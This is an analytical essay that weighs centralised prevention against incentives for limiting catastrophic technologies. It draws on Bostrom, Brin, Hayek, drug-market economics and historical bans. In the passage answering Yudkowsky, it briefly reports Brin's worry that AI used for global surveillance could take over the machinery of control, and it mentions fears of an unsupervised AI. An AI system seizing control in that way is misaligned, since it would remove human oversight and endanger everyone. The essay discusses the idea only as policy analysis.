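# Central control or incentives: when dangerous technologies need centralised prevention

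## The question and the two answers to it

Societies have two broad ways of limiting the harm from a powerful technology. They can stop dangerous acts before they happen, or they can give people reasons not to commit them. If a factory discharges waste into a river, a government can tax every tonne or a court can make the owners compensate the people downstream. Either gives the owners a reason to install filters, without anyone having to watch the factory constantly. If the factory cheats for a year, the river gets dirtier, but inspectors eventually notice and the owners pay then. A fine, a prison sentence or a lawsuit against his estate would not deter a man who wants to release a pathogen and expects to die in the attempt. By the time a court could act, the disease would be spreading. Somebody has to stop him beforehand, either by catching him while he prepares or by keeping the pathogen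 and the equipment for making it out of his reach.

Most people and firms resemble the factory owners, but a few do not. The dispute is about what to do as technology gives those few more destructive capabilities. It comes up over nuclear materials, synthetic biology and, more recently, AI.

Centralised prevention means that an authority blocks a dangerous act, or access to the means for it, before any harm occurs. Incentive-based constraint leaves people able to act, but uses penalties, liability, insurance, prices or the scrutiny of rivals to give them reasons to avoid harmful acts.

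### Where the line runs

The state can use either central control or incentives, so the choice between them is not a choice between the state and the market, or between having a state and having none. Courts and taxes are state institutions that work through incentives, because the polluter stays free to pollute but pays for it. Even a police force can work in both ways. Arresting a murderer after the killing helps deter later murders, while breaking up a plot during its preparation is preventive policing. Many schemes combine the two. A rule that nobody may work with a dangerous pathogen without a background check is prevention, and the fine for a laboratory that skips the check is an incentive.

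David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer who has argued for decades against rule from above, draws the line in much the same place. In *Disputation Arenas*, he argues that the size of government matters only marginally compared with "fierce and reciprocal criticism". In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *David Brin on Disputation Arenas*, the same essay lists the justice system with science, democracy and fair markets as one of the marvels of the age. Brin calls what they have in common reciprocal accountability, meaning that rivals of similar power expose and check one another's errors and abuses. He wants the courts to be part of this system but objects to any authority that nobody can check.

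That centralised authority can be a firm, a state or a world body. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an influential 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has examples of all three. It suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that members of the public would not own the machines. A company would then act as the authority when it turned down a suspicious order. States can vet the staff of certain laboratories, and a global institution could inspect every country for nuclear weapons. In each case one decision-maker, or a handful of them, can refuse, and the person refused cannot get permission elsewhere. Brin is suspicious of all these kinds of authority. He regards rule by an oligarchy of owners and rule by a party elite as nearly the same thing described in different words, and he holds that all power centres need scrutiny and try to avoid it.

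Prevention does not have to be centralised. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technologies, sketches an alternative in *Defend Against Physical Threats*. Many automated systems under separate owners would each watch for attacks and also watch one another. The design aims to block attacks without giving anyone the final say. Whether or not it would work, it shows that a need for prevention does not by itself establish a need for central control.

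### The two claims

The case against control from above rests on history. In *Central Control over AI... and everything else*, Brin (2018) wrote that government by a single dominant caste had proved "universally calamitous across 6000 years", because rulers suppress the criticism that would reveal their mistakes. The economics site Econlib (2006) quoted a more hopeful version of this argument from another of his essays, under the name "John Locke's wager". It holds that people who deal with one another freely, within rules, will solve problems better than an elite that decides for them. In its strongest form, the first claim is that attempts to eliminate bad outcomes from above have mostly failed, across thousands of years and most human societies, and that mutual accountability has done better.

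The second claim is about the future. Bostrom proposes that there may be some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless states gain far greater powers of preventive policing, the world gains far stronger global governance, or both. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Of the several dangers that could fit this description, the most relevant here is what the Foresight Institute calls "small kills all", in which ever fewer people can cause ever greater destruction. The claim in that case is that once a small group can cause mass destruction, some group eventually will, and only an authority able to intercept nearly every attempt can prevent it. Bostrom calls the general hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would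 be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Brin attributes a similar view to "Chinese intellectuals", according to James Risberg's summary of one of his seminars in Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*. In this account, they hold that "small kills all" is why a society needs to be shaped like a pyramid, since without central control nobody will catch the anomaly that kills everyone. The summary names none of them. The one Chinese advocate of central control whom Brin discusses at length elsewhere is Feng Xiang, a professor of law at Tsinghua University, whose argument does not involve small malevolent groups. As Brin reports it, Feng expects AI to destroy jobs and concentrate wealth, fears that an unsupervised AI could itself become an existential danger, and concludes that a socialist state should control the technology. It is therefore unclear how many Chinese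 thinkers would recognise the view Brin attributes to them as their own. This matters little here, because Bostrom makes the argument in full and under his own name.

Brin also takes the danger seriously. In a blog post from the start of the same year, Brin (2018) called it "a tenable hypothesis and worry" that technology will let lone individuals slay billions, and he asked for vigorous precautions. (He ranked this hypothesis below five or six others as an explanation of why astronomers find no alien civilisations.) Both men think somebody has to watch for dangerous people, but Brin wants peers and neighbours to do it, whereas Bostrom looks to the state. Brin also thinks that the ratio of sane to insane users of a dangerous technology can converge towards safety, but only in an open society.

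The two claims are logically compatible. Brin judges whole systems of government, including how they manage harvests, wars and censorship. Bostrom's argument is about a narrower ability, which is to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority of people condemn. Six thousand years of bad rule by kings is weak evidence about whether a DNA company can refuse an order, but much better evidence about what happens once a ruler can watch everybody. Even if Bostrom is right that this ability is necessary, it does not follow that anyone can build it.

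### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether centralised prevention is necessary, whether it can work, and whether it is worth its dangers.

Central prevention is necessary for a technology only if penalties, liability, mutual scrutiny and distributed defences would together leave a risk that people could not reasonably accept. Evidence that the technology is frightening is not enough to show this, and neither is the failure of one alternative.

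Whether prevention can work depends on details such as those Bostrom lists: how long an attacker needs to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from legitimate activity. It also depends on how many people are involved and what they are like. In 1975 biologists paused certain genetic engineering experiments under a moratorium associated with the Asilomar conference in California. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity* describes this as a pause that really did work, "once", when the important participants were few, known, transparent and mature. Those biologists restrained themselves by consensus, so the episode is little evidence of what an authority can impose on people who do not agree. It does suggest that prevention is easier when there are few people to keep track of.

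The third question is what else an authority might do with its new powers. The Foresight Institute describes this as a second trap, the opposite of "small kills all". A world power strong enough to stop every rogue individual is also something malevolent people would want to seize, and a single point of failure for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges dangers like these and expressly declines to say whether such powers would be good overall. He claims only that his argument gives one reason for such powers, which other reasons might outweigh, though people sometimes read his paper as a plea for universal surveillance.

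Brin's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how easily the questions merge. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that if anyone builds a superhuman AI, everyone will die. Brin (2025), in *AI and consciousness -- and a positive-sum tomorrow*, replied that if such an AI is possible at all, only an absolute dictatorship with total surveillance of the planet could stop somebody from building it in a secret laboratory or a basement. He added that the surveillance would itself require AI, which could then take over the machinery of control. (He also asserted, without giving a source, that China's Politburo is following exactly this plan.) Brin thus grants Bostrom's point that stopping every attempt takes extraordinary power. His point about dictatorship addresses the third question, and his point about surveillance defeating itself addresses the second. Neither addresses the first, whether anything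 milder would be enough. For that he has a separate proposal, to reward AI systems for exposing one another's errors and malice, which Brin (2026) defends on the ground that reciprocal competition is the only method that ever tamed human predators.

A control might be necessary but unworkable, so that a society that adopts it bears the dangers of central control and gets no protection. It might work well but be unnecessary. It might also be necessary and effective but still do more harm than it prevents, if the risk is small enough and the government bad enough.

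### Reducing a harm and eliminating it

Whether central prevention is necessary depends heavily on how much of a harm a society can tolerate. Bostrom uses murder, which continues although every state forbids it, to show that even highly functional states cannot perfectly regulate what individuals do. Societies survive this because each murder does limited damage, and a policy that halves the number of murders removes about half of the harm. Pollution is similar because dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, a government can hold polluters to account afterwards, and society can tolerate a few of them escaping. Incentives work well in cases like these, where the task is to reduce the harm.

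Incentives are much worse at eliminating harmful acts than at reducing them, because some people do not respond to incentives. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual, meaning the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, mental illness and curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. This number is a guess, but the argument requires only that it is above zero. He says deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

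The important quantity is then the leak rate, the share of attempts that get past a control. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people attempt an attack over several years, each with the same independent chance of getting through. If the leak rate is *p*, the expected number of successful attacks is 100*p*, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

| Leak rate | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
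|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

If each successful attack kills a few people, the middle column matters most, and cutting the success rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is a large gain because it prevents nine in ten of those attacks. If a single success is enough to devastate civilisation, the last column matters most, and the same improvement still leaves a more than even chance of devastation. The exact figures are unreliable because real attempts would not be independent. Attackers learn from one another, and one hidden flaw can let many of them through. But the gap between the two columns does not depend on these details.

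Two of Bostrom's scenarios illustrate the same point without the algebra. In both, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a weapon. The weapon is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in the first scenario, and a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release in the second. Because the difficulty is the same, the same number of teams would presumably try. Yet most cities would probably survive in the first scenario, while Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years in the second. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier raises the related point that complexity makes attack easier and defence harder, which becomes catastrophic as the effects of an attack grow.

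Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to bring down civilisation with a future technology. It might be one or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers therefore helps only if the number required lies between the old number and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the chance of that is between 10 and 5 per cent, in line with his estimate.

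Incentives can still help against catastrophic harms. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the leak rate, so a tenfold cut in either has the same effect. Many would-be attackers presumably care about their lives, their families or their cause, and penalties can deter some of them. But some people will not be deterred by any penalty, so penalties can reduce the number of attempts only so far. Beyond that point, further safety has to come from a lower leak rate or from defences that limit the damage when an attack gets through.

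## Why suppression from above often fails, and where it has worked

Customs officers, censors and drug squads have tried for centuries to reduce how much banned material gets through, and their record is the main evidence for the claim that suppression from above does not work. They have often failed, for different reasons. Sometimes the authority knows too little to act well. Sometimes the information exists, but officials hide bad news from their superiors. And sometimes the ban makes evasion so profitable that a new seller replaces every one the police catch.

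### What the centre does not know

The best-known version of the argument from ignorance is the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that if a single mind knew every resource, technique and preference, finding the best use of everything would be a problem of pure logic. But this knowledge is scattered among many people. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. They cannot pass this on to a planning board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide the matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision, using prices to coordinate with everyone else. If a source of tin disappears, for example, the price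 rises and thousands of users economise, although hardly any of them know the cause and nobody has given an order.

A black market works very much like Hayek's tin market. When police seize a shipment, the price rises, and growers, pilots and chemists who have never heard of the seizure have reason to supply more. They also know things that a police commander in the capital does not, such as which road has no checkpoint this month and which harbour official takes bribes. This helps explain why arresting the leaders of a trade often achieves so little, since nobody needs to organise their replacement.

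Two of Hayek's own remarks limit the knowledge argument. He admitted that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. He also wrote that central planning would be much easier if plans could stay fixed for long periods. Running an economy takes millions of decisions that change daily, whereas a company that refuses to make the DNA of certain viruses needs a list of sequences, which biologists can revise occasionally. So the argument is strong against an authority that wants to direct what everybody does, but much weaker against one that wants to stop a single, well-defined activity. It becomes strong again if the dangerous activity looks like ordinary work, because only the people in the next laboratory may be able to tell the difference.

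People also apply the analogy with central planning to AI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence centralises decisions and so mirrors "failed historical approaches". It points to the billion dollars that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in the language model GPT-3, which a staff of about 150 developed. It calculates that investment per employee was about the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. This shows that few people directed the money, but not that they directed it badly. GPT-3 is also an odd example of failed planning, because it led to ChatGPT.

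### Errors that nobody reports

Brin objects to hierarchy more for its errors than for its ignorance. According to the Foresight Institute summary of his seminar, he regards societies in which a few rule the many as stable but always "stupid", though he considers China's less so than the rest. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) writes that control by a monolithic caste brings stability along with "sterility, brittleness and locked-in stupidity".

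Central control can fail even when the rulers are competent, because their subordinates have reason to hide bad news. Suppose a district official discovers that his superior's policy is failing. He may lose his post if he reports it, while the harm from keeping quiet will fall on other people later, so he sends up falsely good figures. His superior faces the same choice and inflates them a little more. A newspaper or an opposition party would gain by exposing the mistake, but the ruler has shut them down.

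During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was probably about 200 million, and the state took grain from the villages based on such reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him, and other officials learned that criticism was dangerous. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

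Brin offers less evidence for his broader claims. According to the seminar summary, he said that 90 per cent of error detection is "flat and reciprocal", but it gives no count to support the figure. He also believes that the open institutions of the last two centuries have found more errors than all hierarchies combined, which may be true but would be very hard to measure. A reader replied under his 2026 post that nearly all the firms in Brin's competitive markets are hierarchies too. This seems right, and it limits what his argument can prove, because hierarchies can apparently work well enough when outsiders are able to expose their mistakes and survive doing so. Brin accepts in the post that competition collapses unless some entity makes the rules, and he says it is still unclear how well China's combination of party rule above and competition below will work. An agency that screens DNA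 orders might well hide its failures if it audits itself, which is a good reason to have outsiders inspect it rather than to do without it.

### How a ban rewards evasion

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) model the third mechanism in more detail in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. In their model, a government bans a product and punishes the suppliers it catches. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. Demand is inelastic if the quantity falls by less than 1 per cent, as one would expect for an addictive product.

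In their model a supplier's cost per unit sold is

(*c* + *A*)(1 + *θ*) + *θF*

where *c* is the cost of making the product legally, *A* is what the supplier spends on evading the police, *F* is the penalty per unit caught, and *θ* is the odds of capture (the chance of being caught divided by the chance of getting through). Take some invented numbers. A drug costs $10 a unit to make legally. After the ban, suppliers spend $2 a unit on concealment, lose one unit in five, so that *θ* is 0.25, and pay a penalty of $20 on each unit they lose. The cost per unit sold is then 12 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 20, or $20. If the government raises the penalty to $100 and nothing else changes, the cost is $40. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost, and the price determines how much people buy.

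| Price per unit | Sales if elasticity is −0.5 | Revenue | Sales if elasticity is −1.5 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (legal) | 100 | $1,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $20 | 71 | $1,414 | 35 | $707 |
| $40 | 50 | $2,000 | 12.5 | $500 |

When demand is inelastic, the harsher ban halves consumption but doubles suppliers' revenue. For small changes, Becker and colleagues give the rule that the percentage change in revenue is (1 + *ε*) times the percentage change in cost, where *ε* is the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of −0.5, enforcement that adds 10 per cent to costs adds about 5 per cent to revenue.

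In this model, suppliers' average profit stays at zero because the extra revenue pays for concealment, lost goods and penalties. But a supplier who never gets caught spends $12 a unit and sells at $20 under the milder penalty or $40 under the harsher one, so raising the penalty raises his profit from $8 a unit to $28. Over time the trade passes to people who are good at not getting caught. Becker and colleagues note that when the United States banned alcohol, most legal producers left the business and firms more skilled at evading or bribing the police took over.

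Becker and colleagues also ask how much harm a good must do before banning it is worthwhile. Suppose that policing is free, that the price elasticity of demand is −0.5 and that the last unit sold is worth its $10 price to the user. Preventing that sale takes $10 of value from the user and raises the suppliers' total revenue by $10, all of which they spend on staying in business. The ban is therefore worthwhile only if the unit would have done more than $20 of harm to other people. A tax can do better if the police make underground selling more expensive than paying the tax, because sellers will then stay legal and pay it. Becker and colleagues conclude that the best tax could reduce consumption by more than the best-run ban. These results depend on the elasticity, which is not well known. They put the central estimate for illegal drugs at about −0.5 but call the evidence unreliable, and they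 expect demand for addictive goods to respond more to price in the long run than in the short run.

Only part of this carries over to weapons. A device that could kill thousands of people easily passes the cost test, because the harm far exceeds anything a buyer could legitimately gain. Sales also fall in every row of the table, so the model gives no reason to think that enforcement is useless. The reward for successfully evading the ban does carry over, but the size of the market matters a great deal. A handful of would-be mass murderers probably can't support the kind of smuggling industry, with established routes, that millions of regular customers can, although a rich group or a hostile state might pay one supplier very well.

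### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933 the US constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists have to infer how much people drank. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates this from statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness, based on how those figures moved with consumption when alcohol was legal. It estimates that consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its level before the ban, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent of that level within several years. Consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and took about another decade to return to its earlier level.

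We would expect the rebound if suppliers needed a few years to build a new industry. The lack of a jump after repeal is harder to interpret. It may mean that by 1933 the ban was no longer stopping much. But the Depression had also made people poor, and Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) point out in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* that restrictions did not disappear everywhere at once.

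Each of the indirect measures is flawed, because cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking and the number of arrests depends on how keen the police are to make them. Other work by Miron gives smaller effects. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) used death rates from individual states and found that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) had concluded that the effect on drinking was modest and that the ban might even have increased it. The estimates for the later years thus range from a fall of about a third to no fall at all, which is far from elimination.

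The ban also changed what people drank. An analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute cites prices from the time, when beer rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits by only 270 per cent. If illegal sellers mainly need to avoid detection, spirits have an advantage because small bottles are easier to hide than barrels of beer. Some of the drink was also poisonous. Jacks and colleagues found, using annual deaths by city, that repeal was associated with an 11.6 per cent fall in fatal accidents other than car accidents, a category that includes poisonings.

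If the Cato prices are right, Prohibition fits the inelastic columns of the table. If spirits cost 3.7 times as much as before and consumption fell to 65 per cent of its old level, drinkers spent about 2.4 times as much. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources and treats all drink as spirits. But Miron found some support for the opposite view, that prices did not rise much because bootleggers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. In that case, the ban failed because enforcement barely raised sellers' costs, and their total revenue may have fallen.

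### Cocaine, and the exception of Afghan opium

Drug control is a more current test. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates cocaine production from the area under coca, which satellites can photograph, the yield of the fields, and the amount of cocaine that laboratories extract. Governments separately report what they seize. Production reached about 4,100 tonnes of pure cocaine in 2024, a fourfold increase within a decade, according to UNODC's latest annual survey, as reported in *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming, UN drug report shows* (Murphy, 2026).

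Governments seized 2,275 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, 68 per cent more than in 2019, according to UNODC figures on the UN information service ReliefWeb. Production that year was 3,708 tonnes, so seizures equalled 61 per cent of output. The true share intercepted was lower, because dealers dilute cocaine and much of what police seize is not pure. Even if all of it had been pure, more than 1,400 tonnes would have got through, which is more than the whole world produced ten years earlier. The number of users rose from 17 million to 25 million in a decade. According to Veja's *Comércio global de cocaína e metanfetamina está em expansão recorde, aponta ONU*, a Brazilian account of the 2026 report, purity rose and prices fell, the opposite of what would have happened if police had been gaining on the supply.

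The traffickers adapted too. Cocaine seizures in western and central Europe rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, and in 2024 traffickers turned away from the large shipments they had often hidden among fruit, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), a UN summary. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), by a network that campaigns for drug-policy reform, treats the whole UN report as a record of markets evolving under police pressure. It cites a 34 per cent rise over ten years in the number of people who use any illegal drug, to 331 million. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it comes from better data and population growth, as Chloé Carpentier of UNODC explained when she presented the report at the United Nations.

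The effect of the cocaine ban is also hard to measure, because we can't observe the same world with cocaine legal. Perhaps 25 million people use cocaine, while more than two billion drink alcohol. The two drugs differ in many ways, but the law probably explains some of this gap. Cocaine control has clearly failed to eliminate the trade or stop it growing, but it may have kept the trade much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

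Opium production, by contrast, has fallen. After the Taliban retook Afghanistan they banned the crop, and Afghan production fell from 6,200 tonnes in 2022 to 296 tonnes in 2025, according to *ООН* (2026), an account of the same report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Farmers in Myanmar grew more, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. World production is now about 2,100 tonnes, down from more than 10,000 in 2017. This is suppression from above, by a government about as strictly hierarchical as any today, and it has succeeded in cutting production. The success may not last. The Taliban also banned poppies in 2000, and Afghan production fell from almost 3,300 tonnes to under 200 in a year, but it recovered completely when they lost power.

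Demand for opioids hasn't gone away either. Veja reports that new synthetic opioids, some stronger than heroin, may be filling part of the gap in supply. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances of all kinds on the market in 2024, 118 of them for the first time. Chemists can make synthetic opioids indoors, where satellites can't detect them. The Taliban removed most of the opium poppy crop, but it is much less clear how far they reduced the harm from opioids.

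### Where suppression has worked

The eradication of smallpox shows that attempts to eliminate bad outcomes from above can succeed. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, the disease infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about two million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Vaccinators searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, so they did not need to reach everybody. The campaign did run into hidden errors, because local officials in India concealed outbreaks to avoid blame. In October 1973 search teams in two Indian states found around 10,000 cases that the regular reports had missed. The organisers overcame this by sending their own searchers and, later, by paying rewards to people who reported a case. Most people accepted the vaccine willingly, although in South Asia some teams broke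 into houses and vaccinated families by force.

Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It has no animal host, it leaves a visible rash, and nobody was buying it, so there were no sellers to bribe officials or find new routes around controls. Prevention did much worse when people wanted the virus. The Soviet Union had proposed the eradication campaign and donated much of the vaccine, yet it secretly developed smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, disclosed this after he defected.

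In the late 1980s, factories made more than a million tonnes a year of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, for refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Despite this demand, countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances controlled under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Chemical firms could sell substitutes that kept food cold, which was what customers wanted. A few large firms made most of the supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments combined the ban with incentives, including a US tax on the chemicals, payments to poorer countries and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out.

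Some people still cheated. After 2012, emissions of the banned compound CFC-11 rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. Scientists detected the rise by sampling the air and published the finding in 2018. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The cheating may have delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but a five-year delay in detecting an illegal pathogen could do far more harm.

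Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade took decades to succeed. Parliament banned British participation in 1807, and over the next half-century the Royal Navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed some 150,000 people. During the same period slavers forced roughly three million more Africans onto ships, about a quarter of the trade's all-time total of 12.5 million. The patrols freed about one captive in twenty. For forty years strong demand, high profits and the size of the ocean helped the trade survive. Then in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slavers, and Brazil passed and enforced a new law against the trade. More than 50,000 captives had landed there in 1849. Fewer than 4,000 landed in 1851, and under a thousand in 1852. Planters still wanted captives, since slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888, but the government had started to police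 the ports where the ships had to land. The trade to Cuba lasted until the 1860s.

Airport screening worked much faster. Between 1968 and 1972 hijackers seized or tried to seize more than 130 American aircraft. US airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, and attempts fell from around 30 in 1972 to one or two in 1973. The economist William Landes later estimated that without screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, on top of the 11 that took place. Screening was not the only change, since Cuba, the favourite destination, agreed in February 1973 to prosecute hijackers or send them back. In 2015 undercover testers reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, so screening apparently works largely by deterring people from trying. It did not deter the nineteen men who were ready to die on 11 September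 2001. They got through with small knives, which the rules allowed, and killed nearly 3,000 people.

The last case is the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, which Brin offers as an exception to his own rule. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and the pause lasted until about 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on safety rules. In the book excerpt in Metro Silicon Valley, Brin adds that the governments concerned supported the pause and that the resulting procedures worked for almost half a century. He doubts that anyone could repeat it by force, because he thinks a resented suspension would drive talented people into secret laboratories, much as American anti-communism in the 1950s drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China. Asilomar is the weakest of the five examples of successful suppression, because the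 pause lasted seven months, the scientists imposed it on themselves, and they had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Demand | Substitute | Where a control could bite | Visibility | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alcohol | Strong, widespread | Poor | Countless stills and bars | Low | Perhaps two-thirds of earlier consumption |
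| Cocaine | Strong | Other drugs | Many farms, routes and dealers | Crop high, shipments low | Supply for 25 million users |
| Afghan opium | Strong, mostly abroad | Synthetic opioids | Farmland under one government | High | About 5% of earlier production |
| Smallpox | None | Not needed | Contacts of each patient | High | No natural cases since 1977 |
| CFCs | For cooling, not for CFCs | Good | A few large producers | High, with a delay | About 1%, plus some cheating |
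| Slave trade | Strong | Poor | Many ships, fewer ports | Low at sea, higher in port | About three million people after 1807 |
| Hijacking | Few people | Other crimes | Airport gates | High at the gate | Rare attacks, one of them catastrophic |
| Recombinant DNA | Moderate | Other experiments | A few laboratories | High among colleagues | No known breach |

Suppression tends to fail where demand is strong, as economics predicts, but it can still succeed. Despite demand from Brazilian planters for slaves and from users for heroin, both supplies collapsed once a government controlled the places where ships had to land or poppies had to grow. The number of potential offenders matters less than the number of places they have to pass through. Any airline passenger might be a hijacker, but all passengers have to go through the gate. Being able to detect an activity helps only if somebody can act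 on the information. Satellites can detect coca fields in Colombia about as well as they could detect poppy fields in Afghanistan, but the Colombian state does not have the same control over the land.

Whether successful suppression lasts seems to depend most on having a good substitute. CFCs have stayed out of use because hardly anyone wants them back. Opium's substitute made suppression harder because it served the same users and was more difficult for the authorities to find. Anyone banning a dangerous technology has to ask whether people are more likely to switch to something safer or to something easier to hide.

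With only eight cases, and favourable conditions that tend to occur together, nobody can tell how much each condition contributes. "Worked" also means different things for different cases in the table. The ozone layer could withstand thousands of tonnes of illegal CFC-11. Air travel survived occasional hijackings after 1973, and people who consider screening a success are mostly counting hijackings rather than deaths. Smallpox is the only case in which the authorities needed to reach zero and did.

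### Whether the historical claim survives

In *Contemplating life*, Brin (2024) makes the very broad claim that pyramids of power dominated by brutal men ruled 99 per cent of human societies.

If 99 per cent of societies were pyramids, though, one would expect pyramids to have produced nearly all of history's disasters even if the form of government made no difference. If every society suffered one catastrophe a century, pyramids would account for 99 per cent of the catastrophes. By the same reasoning, they would account for most of the achievements, such as irrigation systems. A fair comparison needs the rate of failure per society, but open societies are too few and too recent to provide a reliable one. Brin's list is essentially Athens, Florence and the modern West, and the modern societies also had steam engines and vaccines, which could explain some of their success. He would answer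 that openness produced these technologies, and he may be right, but counting the failures of kings is not evidence for that claim.

The choice of cases can bias the conclusion in either direction. Unsolved problems get more attention than solved ones. Drugs are in the news every year, while hardly anyone under fifty thinks about CFCs in hairspray, so a list of the bans that come to mind will consist mostly of failures. The five successes here create the opposite bias because they were chosen for having succeeded. Nobody has drawn a random sample of everything governments have tried to suppress, and it is not obvious how anyone could. The verdict also depends on the date. An observer in 1845 would have judged the effort to suppress the slave trade a failure. An observer in the summer of 2001 would have called the Taliban's first opium ban a success, but by the end of 2002 would have called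 it a failure.

The Montreal Protocol combined mutual accountability with rule from above. Sovereign states negotiated it and monitored one another, but a factory owner who wanted to keep making CFCs faced a state-backed ban in which he had no say. Counting every success as mutual accountability and every failure as hierarchy would make the claim that suppression from above fails true by definition, and therefore useless, because no evidence could count against it.

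Authorities have suppressed particular things, some of them profitable, and in at least one case completely, so "ineffective over long history" is false as a general claim. But bans have a poor record where many people want the product, many others can supply it in small amounts that are easy to hide, and the obvious substitutes are no safer. Rulers whom nobody can contradict also have a terrible record of noticing their own mistakes, which matters for how a society should govern any preventer it creates.

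The successes are only limited evidence for centralised prevention. Bostrom's argument requires an authority that can stop nearly every attempt by people who are hidden, determined and able to learn. Smallpox ended because nobody was trying to keep it going. Slave traders were determined, and they shipped three million people across the ocean before governments stopped them. The hijackers of 2001 were the closest to the attackers Bostrom has in mind, and the authorities did not stop them.

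## How incentives restrain dangerous conduct

Unlike the hijackers of 2001, most people and firms who endanger others have something to lose. Fines, lawsuits, insurance premiums, tradable permits and hostile competitors all rely on this. These incentives differ mainly in who has to find out what before they take effect.

### When punishment deters

The basic condition for deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a crime as a gamble. If *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* its severity in money and *g* the offender's gain, punishment deters a risk-neutral person when the expected penalty, *pF*, is greater than *g*.

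Suppose a haulier can save $50,000 by tipping toxic waste into a quarry. If inspectors catch one offender in ten and the fine is $300,000, his expected fine is $30,000, so he tips the waste. If inspectors catch one in five, his expected fine rises to $60,000 and he pays for proper disposal. Doubling the fine to $600,000 would have the same effect and cost the government less, because it has to pay inspectors but collects fines. On this reasoning alone, the government should employ few inspectors and set very large fines.

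The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent support for the deterrent effect of certainty of punishment than for that of severity. He added that the certainty that matters is the chance of arrest, since few researchers have tested the later steps of conviction and sentence separately. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, similarly found that crime falls when cities hire or redeploy police but responds less clearly to longer sentences. In separate work on American cities, the two economists estimated that 10 per cent more police officers reduce violent crime by about 3 per cent and property crime by about 2 per cent.

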